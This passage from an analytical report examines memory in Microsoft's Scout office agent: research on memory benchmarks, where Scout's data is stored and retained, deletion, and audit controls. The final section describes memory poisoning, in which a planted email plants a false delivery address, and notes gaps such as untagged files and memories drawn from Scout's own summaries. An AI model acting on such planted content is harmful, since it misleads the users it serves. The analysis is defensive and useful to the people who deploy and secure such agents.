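Another part of the experiment supports keeping such a record. On LoCoMo, Memora scored 83.3 percent when it gave the model only extracted facts and 86.3 percent when it also included the original passages. The passages made the retrieved text more than four times as long. Answers took an average of 5.7 seconds with the more elaborate search and 1.1 seconds with a simple search, which scored 84.9 percent.

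These tests are limited evidence about an office agent. *H-Mem* (2026), which used both, describes LoCoMo as 1,540 questions about only ten dialogues and notes that language models simulated the conversations in both tests. The questions test recall of what someone said and do not require the agent to schedule a meeting or write a usable report. The comparison shows that selecting from a history can beat rereading all of it, but it does not follow one assistant for months to see whether its work improves.

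Results like these may also become outdated quickly. As models learn to handle longer texts, scores on memory tests increasingly reflect the model's reasoning rather than the design of the memory, according to analyses cited in *Memanto* (2026). With a stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, Memora's lead over the full history might shrink.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that common tests also overstate how well memory systems work because they check whether the agent has the right information without properly accounting for what it should have forgotten. An agent that passes a recall test could therefore still give the manager last month's deadline. When forgetting was included in the score, results fell sharply for every model and memory system tested, and the ranking changed. Systems that did well at recommendations often failed at reasoning.

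Microsoft does not mention Scout in the Memora paper or the blog post. Researchers in the company's Microsoft 365 research group developed Memora, and its code is public, so a future product could use the design, but there is no evidence that Scout does.

### When remembering makes an answer worse

An agent can recall a preference correctly and apply it at the wrong time. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) introduced RPEval, which tests whether a model can tell when a remembered preference is relevant. In one example, a stored preference can lead a model to recommend fast tracks when they conflict with the user's current needs. The paper reports an accuracy gap of 40 to 90 percent between mainstream models and people, with models often personalizing their answers too much.

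Scout could misapply the manager's preference for reports that begin with decisions and turn an apology to a supplier into a list of decisions. This is less likely with skills, because a skill describes the task it is for, while a saved memory such as "prefers decisions first" may not.

Personal history can also make a model less accurate about facts. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) varied how much of a user's history a system added to its prompt, then tested the system on factual questions. Adding more history substantially lowered its score. The paper also simulated lessons in which one model taught another, and the students of personalized teachers learned facts less accurately than the students of standard ones.

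A correction method developed in the same study made the students more accurate in every teacher-student pairing tested, without removing personalization. The damage seems to come from giving personal history too much weight relative to other evidence. An office agent might make a related mistake if months of messages calling a delivery "on track" outweighed one email on Friday reporting a delay. Nobody has published a test of whether Scout does this.

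An agent could also use people's reactions to learn when to leave a memory out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which users compared responses that drew on their memories in different ways. The researchers used these choices to train a second model that scores how well a response uses memory. They started from the premise that even correct personal details can make an answer feel distracting, flattering or intrusive.

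### Testing Scout with its memories removed

An organization could test much of this on Scout itself, because the app keeps its forms of personalization fairly separate. The manager might choose twenty recurring tasks, such as the status report, and have Scout draft each one as usual. The manager would then export the saved memories, clear them and repeat the tasks with the same model, app version and source material. A colleague would grade the drafts without knowing which ones were written with the memories, and the manager could import the memories again afterward.

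In further rounds, the manager could remove the custom skills or switch off Work IQ in the permission settings. The manager would also have to tell Scout not to search session history, where it might find the old preferences after the memories were gone.

If the reports were just as good without the memories but much worse without the skill, the improvement would have come from the manager's own instructions. Repeating the test three months later, with the same model if still available, would show whether the memories had begun to help more.

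## Where Scout's data is kept and which protections cover it

Scout's memories, skills and automations are stored in different places under different terms. The Data Protection Addendum (DPA), the main contract governing how Microsoft handles business customers' data, covers only part of what Scout stores. Other terms apply whenever Scout sends text to an AI model.

### What Scout stores, and where

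The table is based on Microsoft's responsible AI FAQ from June 2026, with details from the user guide and A Guide to Cloud, whose author checked the app's settings on 12 June. "Connected tools" are programs and services that Scout reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to other software. Purview is Microsoft's set of tools for data retention, legal search, audit and data leak prevention.

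| Kind of data | Location | Terms and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The user's OneDrive, inside the tenant | The DPA, plus the organization's OneDrive and Purview settings |
| Session history | The user's OneDrive, inside the tenant | The DPA, plus the organization's OneDrive and Purview settings |
| Original emails, chats and cloud files | The Microsoft 365 services that already hold them | The organization's existing Microsoft 365 terms and controls |
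| Automation instructions | The user's computer | Outside the DPA; the employer's device controls |
| Output from connected tools | The user's computer | Outside the DPA; the employer's device controls |
| Files Scout creates | The workspace folder on the user's computer | Device controls, and OneDrive's too if the folder syncs there |
| Skills the user writes | The user's computer; one of the two folders also syncs through the cloud | Not specified |
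| Heartbeat prompt and activity log | Not specified | Not specified |
| Text sent to the AI model | GitHub Copilot, and possibly an outside model provider | GitHub's and the provider's terms; several Microsoft 365 protections do not apply |
| Usage data, such as which features someone opens | Microsoft | Microsoft's privacy statement; the app's settings page promises that it contains no conversation content |

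Protection for data stored on the computer depends mostly on the employer. If someone steals the manager's laptop, the automation instructions on it are only as safe as the laptop's password and disk encryption. Microsoft refers organizations to their own "endpoint management and device controls" for this data.

It is less clear where the files Scout creates are stored. According to Microsoft's FAQ, they are on the local machine, but A Guide to Cloud found that the default workspace was a OneDrive for Business folder. Files in such a folder are normally stored both on the computer and in the tenant, so OneDrive's controls would cover the cloud copy. A user who picks a folder outside OneDrive during setup loses those controls.

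A Guide to Cloud lists a setting called memory cloud sync, which is on by default, and suggests a local-only mode for people who handle very sensitive data. The blogger notes that memory entries may include excerpts of the user's prompts. Turning sync off would keep those excerpts off OneDrive, but the DPA presumably wouldn't cover them then, as with automation instructions. Microsoft's getting-started guide mentions a cloud sync setting but doesn't explain what it covers.

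Microsoft's pages do not support the claim in some vendor blogs that Scout also draws on Windows Recall, which regularly saves images of the screen so that the user can search them later. Microsoft's launch post lists chats, email, calendar, contacts, the browser, MCP servers and "local resources" among Scout's sources. "Local resources" is a broad phrase, but neither the FAQ nor the user guide mentions Recall. Scout also runs on macOS, which has no Recall, so its memory cannot depend on the feature.

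### The separate path to the model

Scout stores memories in OneDrive but may send them elsewhere when it uses them. When the manager asks for a status report, the app gathers the request, the relevant emails and perhaps some memories, and sends them to a language model through GitHub Copilot. According to the responsible AI FAQ, GitHub Copilot operates under separate terms, and the material may leave Microsoft 365 and reach outside model providers.

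Microsoft names four protections that do not apply to this processing:

- data residency, which is a commitment about the country or region that holds the data;
- the organization's retention policies, which set how long it keeps data and when it deletes it;
- enforcement of sensitivity labels, the marks such as "Confidential" that can carry rules about a file's use;
- eDiscovery, the search tools that lawyers and investigators use to find records.

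The list ends with "other compliance controls", which Microsoft does not specify. A memory therefore has all the protections while it is stored in OneDrive, but fewer whenever Scout uses it. Deleting it from OneDrive would not delete any copy that GitHub or a model provider had kept.

Microsoft logs each Copilot Chat prompt and response in Exchange, its email system, inside the customer's tenant, so that the organization can audit and search them. Scout, by contrast, keeps its own record of a conversation as session data in OneDrive.

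Microsoft has described Scout's outside processing in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In its general FAQ, Microsoft writes that the GitHub Copilot SDK might connect to external models "as a subprocessor", and it refers readers to the Microsoft 365 Copilot documentation for details. A subprocessor is a company that handles data on behalf of another processor, usually under that processor's contract with the customer, so a reader could conclude that the DPA still covers data sent to the model. The responsible AI FAQ suggests that it doesn't, because it describes separate terms and lists protections that lapse.

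The setup rules are consistent with the responsible AI FAQ. Before anyone in an organization can sign in, an administrator must complete a form accepting that Scout can send data to what Microsoft calls "third-party inference paths", with GitHub given as the example. Inference means running a model to produce an answer. The form is required in addition to joining Frontier. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 Compliance Digest September 2026* (2026) still listed the form as a requirement.

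Microsoft also raised the issue in its notice to administrators, which *What is Microsoft Scout?* (Jain, 2026) dates to 2 June. The notice, as itelio reproduces it, includes a question about whether the change stores new customer data and, if so, where and whether permanently. Microsoft answered yes and mentioned "GitHub-based inference", which "may involve additional handling of customer data", but did not say where the data is stored or for how long.

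### GitHub's terms on providers and retention

GitHub's terms fill part of that gap. In a list from July 2026, GitHub set out who runs the models in Copilot and what each company does with prompts:

| Models | Who runs them | What GitHub lists about the data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | OpenAI, and GitHub on Microsoft's Azure cloud | A zero data retention agreement with OpenAI |
| Most of Anthropic's Claude models | Amazon, Anthropic and Google | Amazon does not store or log prompts; a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, except for some preview features |
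| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon, Anthropic and Google | Anthropic retains prompts and outputs |
| Google's Gemini models | Google | No training on prompts; no retention period listed |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code | GitHub and Microsoft, in the United States | Prompts do not go to Moonshot |

Zero data retention means the provider does not keep the prompt or the answer after handling the request. Scout's users may not see every model in the table. On 12 June, A Guide to Cloud's copy of Scout used Claude Opus 4.7 by default, which falls under the ordinary Claude terms.

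The preview exception might matter for an agent. GitHub's example of a preview feature is tool search, an Anthropic API feature that helps a model find the right tool among many. Anthropic may retain data from such features. It is not public whether Scout uses any of them.

How long data is kept can depend on the choice of model. When GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5 to Copilot on 9 June, it said Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run software that detects harmful use. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reported that Anthropic can keep content that this software flags for up to two years, and that Microsoft was limiting its own staff's use of the model because of the retention policies.

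Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same default. GitHub (2026) offered some large customers an exemption until the end of 2026, after which they will need a new Anthropic arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The arrangement adds automated safety monitoring and gives customers more control over retention, including the option to keep the data in their own storage under their own encryption keys. Both models are off until an administrator enables them, so an organization can avoid the retention by leaving them off. GitHub did not list Scout among the products where users could select Fable 5.1.

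These agreements bind the companies that run the models, but GitHub may keep its own copy. Microsoft said in a post on its community site that GitHub does not retain Business and Enterprise customers' prompts and suggestions from chat and code completion inside a code editor. It said GitHub keeps these customers' prompts and suggestions from other kinds of access for 28 days, and their usage data for two years in either case. A Microsoft training page also gives 28 days as typical for Copilot Chat outside the editor.

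GitHub planned to merge the Copilot chats on its website and in its mobile app with its cloud coding agent on 28 September at the earliest. After that, it planned to keep the conversations for the lifetime of the account.

Scout doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because it is not a code editor and its users don't chat on GitHub's website. Its prompts could fall under the 28-day rule for "other" access, but neither company appears to have published a retention period for Scout. Prompts could be kept for years or not at all, so an administrator would be wise to get the retention period in writing before signing the attestation.

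An organization may be able to restore one of the lapsed protections by paying for GitHub's data residency, which keeps Copilot's processing, logs and usage data within the United States or the European Union. This requires the GitHub Enterprise Cloud with data residency plan, and an administrator has to turn the restriction on. Each request then uses 10 percent more credits, and Copilot offers only models approved for the region. Neither region's list includes Fable 5.

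GitHub promises this restriction for Copilot features in general release and says that preview features will get it when they are generally released. Scout is in preview and GitHub does not mention it, so a European employer could pay for the restriction and still not know whether it applies to Scout's requests.

### What the training promise covers

Microsoft writes in the responsible AI FAQ that "Microsoft Scout doesn't use your data to train AI models." Microsoft does not define "your data" there or say whether the promise extends to the companies that run the models. Those companies have made their own commitments, so the full assurance depends on several promises, each covering a different part of the data's route.

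GitHub's is the most important of these, because its rules differ by type of account. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), from March, introduced training on prompts, suggestions and code snippets from individual consumer accounts unless the person opts out. The change excludes accounts provided by an enterprise or organization. GitHub's data protection agreement with the customer still covers those accounts, and GitHub will not use their data for AI training. Scout requires a Copilot Business or Enterprise licence, so its users' data should be excluded from training. Text that leaves Microsoft 365 is therefore still covered by a contract, though a different one with fewer of the controls that Microsoft 365 administrators are used to.

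The model providers OpenAI and Amazon have promised not to train on this data, and Google has promised the same for Gemini. GitHub says its agreements also bar the companies that run Claude from training on it, and Anthropic does not train on the prompts it retains from Fable.

None of this limits how long a company can keep the data. A provider could store a prompt for 30 days and scan it for misuse without breaking its promise not to train on it.

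According to the settings page reproduced in A Guide to Cloud, the usage data that Microsoft collects does not include conversation content. Microsoft does not specify whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is sent with the response being rated. The promise to exclude conversation content also does not seem to cover other companies' services that Scout contacts for the user. If Scout types a customer's name into a supplier's website, the supplier's terms govern what happens to that name.

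### Two statements about sensitivity labels

According to the Microsoft user guide, Scout tracks the labels on whatever it reads. When it opens an email marked "Confidential", the sensitivity level of the whole session rises, and the app displays the new level. Scout then does not write labelled content to "unprotected destinations", which include Teams channels, plain text files and external tools. If the user asks it to share classified content, it reminds them of the session's level and asks them to confirm.

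The responsible AI FAQ is more cautious. It says Scout can recognize and display labels, but content that Scout creates or changes "may not automatically inherit or enforce those labels in all scenarios". Microsoft tells users to apply the right label themselves before sharing or storing such content.

Both statements can be true, because the user guide describes where Scout will put content that already has a label, while the FAQ concerns the label on new content. Scout could refuse to paste a confidential email into a Teams channel, then summarize the same email in a Word document with no label. The user guide advises people to label documents from a session with a raised level before sending them outside the organization, so it also allows for this case.

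Together, though, the statements leave a gap, because the protection depends on a label that can disappear when Scout rewrites the content. If the manager forgets to label that Word document and opens it with Scout the following week, the new session would have no label to detect. Its level would presumably stay where it was, and no documented rule would keep the summary out of Teams.

It is also unclear how strict the user guide's rule is. Microsoft states without exception that Scout does not write labelled content to unprotected places, then describes a confirmation step for sharing classified content. Users may be able to override the rule by confirming, or the two sentences may cover different actions. Microsoft does not explain whether "labelled content" includes a paraphrase, which is what an AI model usually produces.

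Microsoft made a stronger claim in its launch post than on either page, writing that Purview's labels and data loss prevention are "enforced in the moment, before anything is sent or written". But that post described the announced agent, not the installed app. On another page about the app, Microsoft calls the feature only "sensitivity label tracking". There is no published test of how Scout handles labels, so the FAQ is the safest guide, and an organization should expect its employees to check the labels on Scout's output.

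### One confidential email, step by step

A colleague in purchasing sends the project manager an email labelled "Confidential", saying that a supplier has agreed to do the launch printing for €48,000. While the email is in the mailbox, all of the organization's usual Microsoft 365 protections apply to it.

The manager asks Scout to summarize the morning's messages. Scout opens the email using the manager's permissions. The email's label raises the session's sensitivity level, and from then on Scout should keep the email's content out of Teams channels and text files.

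To write the summary, Scout sends the text of the email through GitHub Copilot to a model such as Claude Opus 4.7. At that point, the Microsoft 365 commitments on residency, retention, label enforcement and legal search no longer apply. The promises not to train on the data still apply, as does the zero-retention agreement with Anthropic if Anthropic runs the model. It is uncertain how long GitHub keeps the prompt. The user guide treats external tools as unprotected destinations, but Scout evidently can still send a labelled email to its own model, because otherwise it could not summarize one.

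Scout might then save a memory such as "Launch printing agreed at €48,000." The memory goes to OneDrive, where the DPA and the organization's OneDrive controls cover it. Its provenance tag should mark it as external, but Microsoft does not mention any way for a memory to have a sensitivity label. If Scout recalls the price in a new conversation two weeks later, the session's level may not rise, because the user guide describes the level rising when Scout reads a labelled email or file. The price would also pass through GitHub Copilot again.

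Finally, the manager creates an automation: "Every Friday, compare the printing invoices with the agreed price of €48,000 and save a short report." This instruction, including the confidential price, is stored on the laptop, outside the DPA. If Scout fetches the invoices from an accounting system through MCP, they also stay on the laptop, outside the DPA. Each Friday, the instruction and the invoices go to the model by the same outside route.

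The report is saved in the workspace folder, possibly without a label. If the folder syncs to OneDrive, the organization's controls apply to the cloud copy, but any rule that depends on a "Confidential" label would not cover an unlabeled copy. Microsoft documents an extra safeguard for heartbeat, which limits outgoing emails and Teams messages to generic content with no private data. It also describes the permissions for automations as restrictive, but does not say whether they include this rule.

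The manager can avoid one of these exposures by leaving the agreed price out of the automation's stored instruction and telling Scout to look it up in the purchasing email each week. Scout then opens the labelled original every time, which should raise the session's sensitivity level before Scout writes the report. The email would still go through GitHub Copilot every Friday.

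## What users and administrators can see, change and delete

The printing price of €48,000 may now be among the project manager's saved memories. The manager can find it in Scout's settings and delete it without asking anyone. Removing all the other copies is harder, and the manager can't delete some of them.

### Viewing and deleting memories

Microsoft's June user guide gives these steps:

1. Open Settings.
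2. Select "View memories" in the Memory section.
3. Review the stored memories and delete any that are no longer relevant.

Screenshots that A Guide to Cloud published on 12 June show more controls. Each entry has an X that deletes it, and a "Clear All" button deletes them all. Other buttons export the memories to a file and import them again. Microsoft's guide doesn't mention these buttons, and the blogger warns that export and import may not appear in every version.

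Neither source shows a way to edit a memory. Suppose Scout has saved "User does not take meetings before 10:00" and the manager wants to add "during school terms". The manager would have to delete the entry, tell Scout the full rule and then check how Scout worded the new one. Exporting the memories, correcting the file and importing it might also work, but Microsoft has not published the file format or explained whether an import replaces the existing entries or adds to them.

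There is also no documented way to pause memory or turn it off. In the permission settings, users can switch off groups of tools (files, shell commands, the browser and Work IQ). Scout can't use a group that is off, because the app leaves those tools out of the instructions it sends to the model. Memory is not one of these groups. Users can change the maximum number of memories, but the screenshot shows only 200, so it is unclear whether they can set it to zero. Someone who wants Scout to remember nothing may have to keep clearing the list of memories.

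### Sync, privacy and conversation settings

Microsoft doesn't explain the app's privacy settings or cloud sync, so most of what is known about them comes from A Guide to Cloud, which lists thirty settings and their defaults.

Nobody has documented whether switching to local-only memory also removes the copy already in OneDrive. It is safer to delete unwanted memories before turning sync off, because the deletion may then reach OneDrive.

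The privacy settings control what the app reports to Microsoft. One switch stops the collection of usage data once the user restarts Scout, and another covers crash reports. A "Clear data" button removes cookies and similar browser storage. The blogger does not connect any of these controls with memories, so users should assume that they don't affect what Scout remembers.

A separate setting, "Auto-delete sessions after", controls how long Scout keeps conversations. The default is "Never", so Scout keeps the full history indefinitely. The blogger suggests 30, 60 or 90 days, to match the organization's retention rules. The setting appears to cover only session history, so a memory could remain for years after the conversation it came from is deleted.

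Uninstalling Scout does not erase its data. On Windows, according to A Guide to Cloud, the app leaves behind a profile folder with the user's settings, memories and custom skills, which all return if the user reinstalls Scout. To erase the computer's copy, the user also has to delete the folder `%APPDATA%\Microsoft Scout`. Any copy in OneDrive would remain, and a new installation might download it.

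### What remains after one deletion

The manager opens the panel and deletes the entry "Launch printing agreed at €48,000." Microsoft has not published what this removes. The table lists where else the price could still be stored, based on how Scout stores its data.

| Where the price may remain | Does deleting the memory remove it? | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing email | No | Delete the email, if the employer's rules allow it |
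| Session history | Undocumented, but probably not, because history is separate from memories | Set conversations to delete automatically |
| A skill that mentions the price | No | Edit the SKILL.md file |
| The Friday automation | No | Edit its prompt in the Automations panel |
| The automation's past runs and reports | No | Delete the report files; Microsoft describes no way to clear the run history |
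| An exported memory file | No | Delete the file |
| Earlier versions or retained copies in OneDrive | Undocumented | Ask an administrator |
| Logs at GitHub or a model provider | Undocumented | Nothing directly; the provider's retention terms apply |

The manager is most likely to come across the copy in session history. If the manager later asks, "What did we agree to pay for the printing?", Scout could search old conversations and find its summary of the purchasing email. The manager might then think the deletion had failed, even though the memory itself was gone.

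The OneDrive row depends on how Scout stores memories. The file name m-memory.json suggests that one file may hold the whole list. If so, deleting a memory changes the file but doesn't remove it, and OneDrive normally keeps earlier versions of a changed file. The old version, with the price in it, could remain available for some time even if the organization had no retention policy.

Scout could also save the price again. Microsoft does not describe any list of deleted facts that Scout should avoid saving. If the manager asks next week for a summary of the purchasing emails, Scout may again select the price as important. The external tag would not prevent this, because it makes Scout check with the user before acting on a memory with that tag, not before saving it. Even the instruction "Don't remember that the printing costs €48,000" might produce a new memory containing the price.

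The manager should therefore deal with the sources before deleting the memory, first by removing the price from the automation and any skills, and then by shortening how long conversations are kept. Checking the Memories panel a week later would show whether the price had come back.

### Requests for access or erasure

Microsoft writes in the responsible AI FAQ that Scout supports requests for access, deletion, rectification and portability "in accordance with Microsoft's privacy standards". Laws such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation give people the right to make such requests about their personal data. The FAQ contains no procedure, contact address or deadline for requests about Scout.

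Users can do most of this themselves for saved memories. They can view and delete memories in the panel and, if the app has an export button, use it to get a portable copy. To correct a memory, they delete the entry and state the fact again.

Seeing, changing or deleting information is harder for people who don't use Scout but appear in someone else's memories. The printing company's sales representative, for example, can't open the manager's Memories panel, and other employees' copies of Scout may also hold information about her. If she asked the manager's employer to erase everything it holds about her, the employer could search the memories in OneDrive, but it would have to check automation instructions on each computer and turn to GitHub for prompts that Scout had already sent to a model. Microsoft does not state whether its support for such requests extends that far.

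### Conditions for access

Scout is off by default. Anyone can install the app, but nobody can sign in until their organization meets the four conditions in Microsoft's access overview. Intune, listed in the table, is Microsoft's service for managing work computers.

| Condition | Where it is set | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier enrolment | Microsoft 365 admin center | Which people get early-access features: nobody, everyone or named users |
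| Device policy | Intune | Which managed computers allow people to sign in to Scout |
| Attestation | An online form | Whether the organization accepts that Scout may send data outside Microsoft 365 |
| GitHub Copilot Business or Enterprise license | GitHub | Which people can use AI models through Scout, and who pays for that use |

If a condition isn't met, sign-in fails and the app shows no clear reason. A Guide to Cloud adds a fifth requirement, a Microsoft 365 Copilot license. A notice in the admin center's Frontier panel confirms it, though the access overview and the requirements list on the download page Microsoft (2026) published on 2 June both omit it. In June that license cost $30 per user per month, on top of $19 or $39 for GitHub Copilot. Scout itself had no extra charge.

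Using the Frontier setting to remove someone's access to Scout also removes their access to the other previews the setting controls. A change can take up to three hours to apply.

The Intune policy affects only Scout. In June, its main setting was still called "Allow Clawpilot Frontier access", after the app's old name. When the setting is off, users may see a waitlist screen that stops them from signing in, according to Microsoft's setup guide. Administrators can assign the policy to every device or to a small pilot group.

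This setting has no effect on regular or beta versions, which "remain available to all users", according to the setting's description as reproduced in Vaishnav K's *How to Set up Microsoft Scout using Intune Configuration*. If Microsoft releases Scout beyond Frontier, an organization that had left the setting off could not rely on it to block Scout.

The attestation commits the organization to terms it might have expected to negotiate. The blogger's screenshot of the form shows nine. One is that Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, its commitment to keep European customers' data in the region, does not apply to Scout during the preview.

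An administrator only has to accept the terms and enter the organization's name and tenant ID. The form does not automatically record who submitted it, so the organization should keep its own note of who agreed and when.

### Policies that affect memory indirectly

An organization can use these conditions to accept or refuse Scout as a whole, but it may not be able to accept Scout without its memory. Microsoft's Intune guide explains only the access setting, and A Guide to Cloud's list of policies includes none that turns memory off. Scout's settings changed often during the preview, so administrators should check the current version of the policy files, which Microsoft publishes on GitHub.

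The policies the blogger does list affect memory in indirect ways:

- `DisableHeartbeat` and `DisableWorkflows` turn off heartbeats and automations. This stops Scout from working unattended with whatever it remembers, but it can still save memories from conversations.
- `ForcePrompt` makes Scout ask before every action. It is unclear whether saving a memory counts as an action.
- `DisabledModels` and `DisabledProviders` restrict which AI models Scout can use. An organization could use them to exclude a model whose provider keeps prompts.
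- `RestrictToWorkspace` keeps Scout inside one folder, which reduces the number of files it could learn from. The blogger considers this the most important policy for people who are not developers.

Memory export could let confidential information leave the organization, since one file may hold months of customer names and decisions. The blogger recommends disabling export for contractors and other less trusted users, but mentions only the user's own settings page as a place to do this, and a contractor could presumably turn it back on there. Automatic deletion of conversations has the same problem, so an employer that wants everyone's conversations deleted after 90 days would have to ask each employee to choose that setting.

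Microsoft describes how administrators can remove access to Scout through Intune, by blocking installation, managing licenses or restricting particular users and groups. It doesn't say that any of these steps deletes what Scout has already saved. Removing access could make deletion harder, because a user who can no longer sign in presumably can't open the Memories panel. An organization that ends a pilot should ask people to export what they need and clear their memories before it removes access.

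### Searching and retaining memories with Purview

Because saved memories are in OneDrive, an authorized administrator could use Purview to search for the €48,000 price during an investigation or preserve it for a lawsuit. According to Microsoft's general guidance on Purview, tenant administrators decide how long to keep most of this data. Material in a legal search case stays until they delete the case.

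Deleting a memory in Scout may therefore hide it only from the manager and Scout. If the manager's OneDrive is under a legal hold, investigators may still be able to find a copy.

Microsoft has not explained how to find Scout's memories in a search. It gives no folder, file name or format, and does not say whether Purview can read the text inside. If all of a person's memories are in one file, Purview would treat them as one item, so an administrator could not, for example, keep decisions for seven years and preferences for one year.

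Microsoft 365 Copilot stores its memories in a different place from Scout, so experience with it is a poor guide here. According to *Control 3.3*, a guide to legal searches of Copilot content, Copilot's memories are contact items in the user's mailbox, which investigators have to search separately. Redmond (2026), in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*, reports that from late October Purview would have separate retention policies for Copilot's conversations and its memories. The new memory policy may not cover Scout.

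The blogger recommends the local-only setting for regulated organizations, together with turning off heartbeats and automations. But a bank or hospital may also be required to retain and produce records, and a OneDrive search presumably can't reach memories that exist only on a laptop. Such an organization has to weigh that problem against the benefits of keeping memories local.

Purview has a feature for deleting OneDrive and SharePoint content before its retention period or hold has ended, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced by cloudscout.one. It includes a simulation mode, a review step and an audit record, and only people with particular Purview roles can use it. Microsoft designed it with Teams recordings and transcripts in mind. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* gave September 2025 as the target for general availability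 and cautioned that removing files regardless of holds is complicated. The feature might help an employer honor an erasure request, but someone would first have to find the right file.

### Records of actions and records of memory

Suppose Scout emails the printing company and quotes the wrong price. The manager's employer would want to know what Scout did and why.

The first part is fairly easy to establish from the email in the manager's sent items and the actions Scout displays in the conversation. If a heartbeat or automation was involved, the app also logs the time and result of each past run. These logs belong to the user's copy of the app, and Microsoft doesn't describe a screen where an administrator can see them for the whole organization.

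There is much less evidence to show whether a saved memory caused the mistake. The memory's provenance tag gives the kind of source it came from but not when Scout used it. Microsoft's documentation does not describe any history of the memories Scout saved, recalled or deleted. The best evidence would be the text Scout sent to the model, which would include any memory it relied on. But that text went through GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft 365's legal search tools do not cover. If the manager has since deleted the memory, the employer may never find out whether it caused the mistake.

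At launch, Microsoft promised controls that would have strengthened the record of actions, beginning with a separate identity for each agent. Petri's *Microsoft Scout* (2026) reported that the agent's permissions would be limited to its current task and that administrators would define which actions and destinations it could use. Microsoft also said it was contributing "policy conformance" to OpenClaw. Petri described this as a way for organizations to check that their systems meet security and compliance requirements. The June guides to the desktop app, which signs in as the user, describe neither these checks nor an organization-wide audit trail.

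Microsoft sells a more general service, Agent 365, which keeps a register of an organization's agents and their owners. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) reported on 17 November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents since the service launched in May. For agents on some outside platforms, administrators can see what someone asked the agent, which models and tools it called and whether it succeeded.

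The November announcement also covered agents that run on employees' own computers. Security teams would be able to find these agents and restrict a risky one without cutting off the employee's access. An employer would want something close to this for Scout, but this control depends on the agent having a separate identity. Microsoft's highlights do not mention Scout. Its Intune guide indicates that Scout appears in the admin center's list of agents if the administrator's account is enrolled in Frontier, but doesn't explain what the administrator can do there.

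Over the summer, Purview gained related tools that monitor agents' activity and flag risky behavior. Microsoft (2026) announced them in a notice updated in May, with general availability due by the end of July. The tools replace users' names with pseudonyms by default and require a Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 subscription. The notice does not name Scout either. Both products are designed to record what agents do, so even if they cover Scout, they may not show what it remembered.

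There is limited evidence that Scout's own controls worked in the preview. Vaishnav K applied the Intune access policy to a test computer and found a Windows event log entry confirming that it had arrived. A Guide to Cloud's screenshots show that the Memories panel and its delete buttons existed. The July release notes copied by Releasebot mention redesigned permissions and better OneDrive syncing, but no new control over memory. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a deleted memory stays deleted or whether a Purview search can find one.

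An organization could test both during a pilot. A volunteer would tell Scout to remember an invented fact, such as a project with an unusual name, and confirm that it appears in the Memories panel. An administrator would then search for the name in Purview. The volunteer would then delete the memory, and over the following weeks the two would check for the name in the panel, in new conversations and in Purview.

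## False memories from outside content and leaks of private facts

One morning, the emails that Scout summarizes for the project manager include a fake message that appears to come from the printing company. It asks customers to send artwork to a new address, which belongs to a stranger.

Without memory, the damage would usually end with the task. Scout might repeat the address in that morning's summary, but not in later conversations. If Scout saves a memory such as "Launch artwork goes to the new address", the error can return in every later task that involves the printer. When someone plants a false memory on purpose, researchers call it memory poisoning, but a supplier's honest mistake about a delivery date could last just as long.

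Scout could also find the fake email again by searching the mailbox. But the search would return the sender, date and full wording, any of which might make the manager suspicious. A saved memory may have none of those clues. In its June post about Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft warned that a planted memory can take effect after the original text is gone, when the user is less aware of it and investigators have more trouble tracing the cause.

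### Scout's documented defense

According to the June documentation, Scout tags emails, web pages and Teams messages as untrusted outside content when it reads them, and treats them as data, not instructions. If an email tells the reader to forward a file, Scout should report the request to the manager without carrying it out. Memories from such material keep an external tag, and Microsoft writes that Scout "confirms with you before acting on them."

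If this works, Scout will stop before it sends the artwork and ask the manager about the address. A call to the printing company would then reveal that the address is fake. Microsoft has not shown what the question looks like. The ordinary approval prompt for an email shows a preview of the message, but the preview would be little help unless it also showed that the address came from an outside source.

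Treating text as data protects against commands better than it protects against false facts. "Artwork goes to this address" contains no command, so Scout can treat it as data and still rely on it when it is false. The confirmation step then has to catch the error, but it applies only when Scout acts on the memory. Sending a file is clearly an action, but it is less clear whether Scout would request confirmation before copying a false delivery date into a status report or leaving a supplier off a shortlist.

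Microsoft's list of tagged material includes emails, web pages and Teams messages, but not files, calendar invitations or the output of connected tools. Scout may tag those too, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed it. If Scout doesn't tag files, a supplier's PDF in the workspace folder could bypass the defense.

It is also unclear what enforces the tag. The app might block an action until the manager answers, or it might only instruct the model to ask, which the model would sometimes fail to do. Microsoft has advised against relying on instructions for a related problem, keeping memories from leaking between users, because "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

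### A conclusion from Scout's own summary

Suppose Scout summarizes the fake email and lists the new address under "Changes to note". The manager reads the summary and moves on to the budget. Later, Scout saves the memory about the artwork, taking it from its own summary.

Microsoft's documentation does not make clear which tag this memory gets. The claim began in an outside email, which suggests the external tag. But Scout drew the memory from its own words in a conversation, which is what "session-inferred" seems to mean. The external tag would be safer, since rewording the claim has not made it more reliable. With the session-inferred tag, the documented promise to ask before acting would no longer cover the memory.

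The app could mark every memory as external if Scout had read outside material earlier in the conversation. Scout already does something similar with sensitivity labels, which raise the sensitivity level of a whole session. But Scout reads email all day, so most of its memories would get the external tag, and it would have to ask about nearly all of them.

The alternative is to let the model judge where each memory came from. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list this as a weak point of agent memory because a model working with text from several sources at once cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from. They also found that the prompts agents use to summarize long conversations typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted material.

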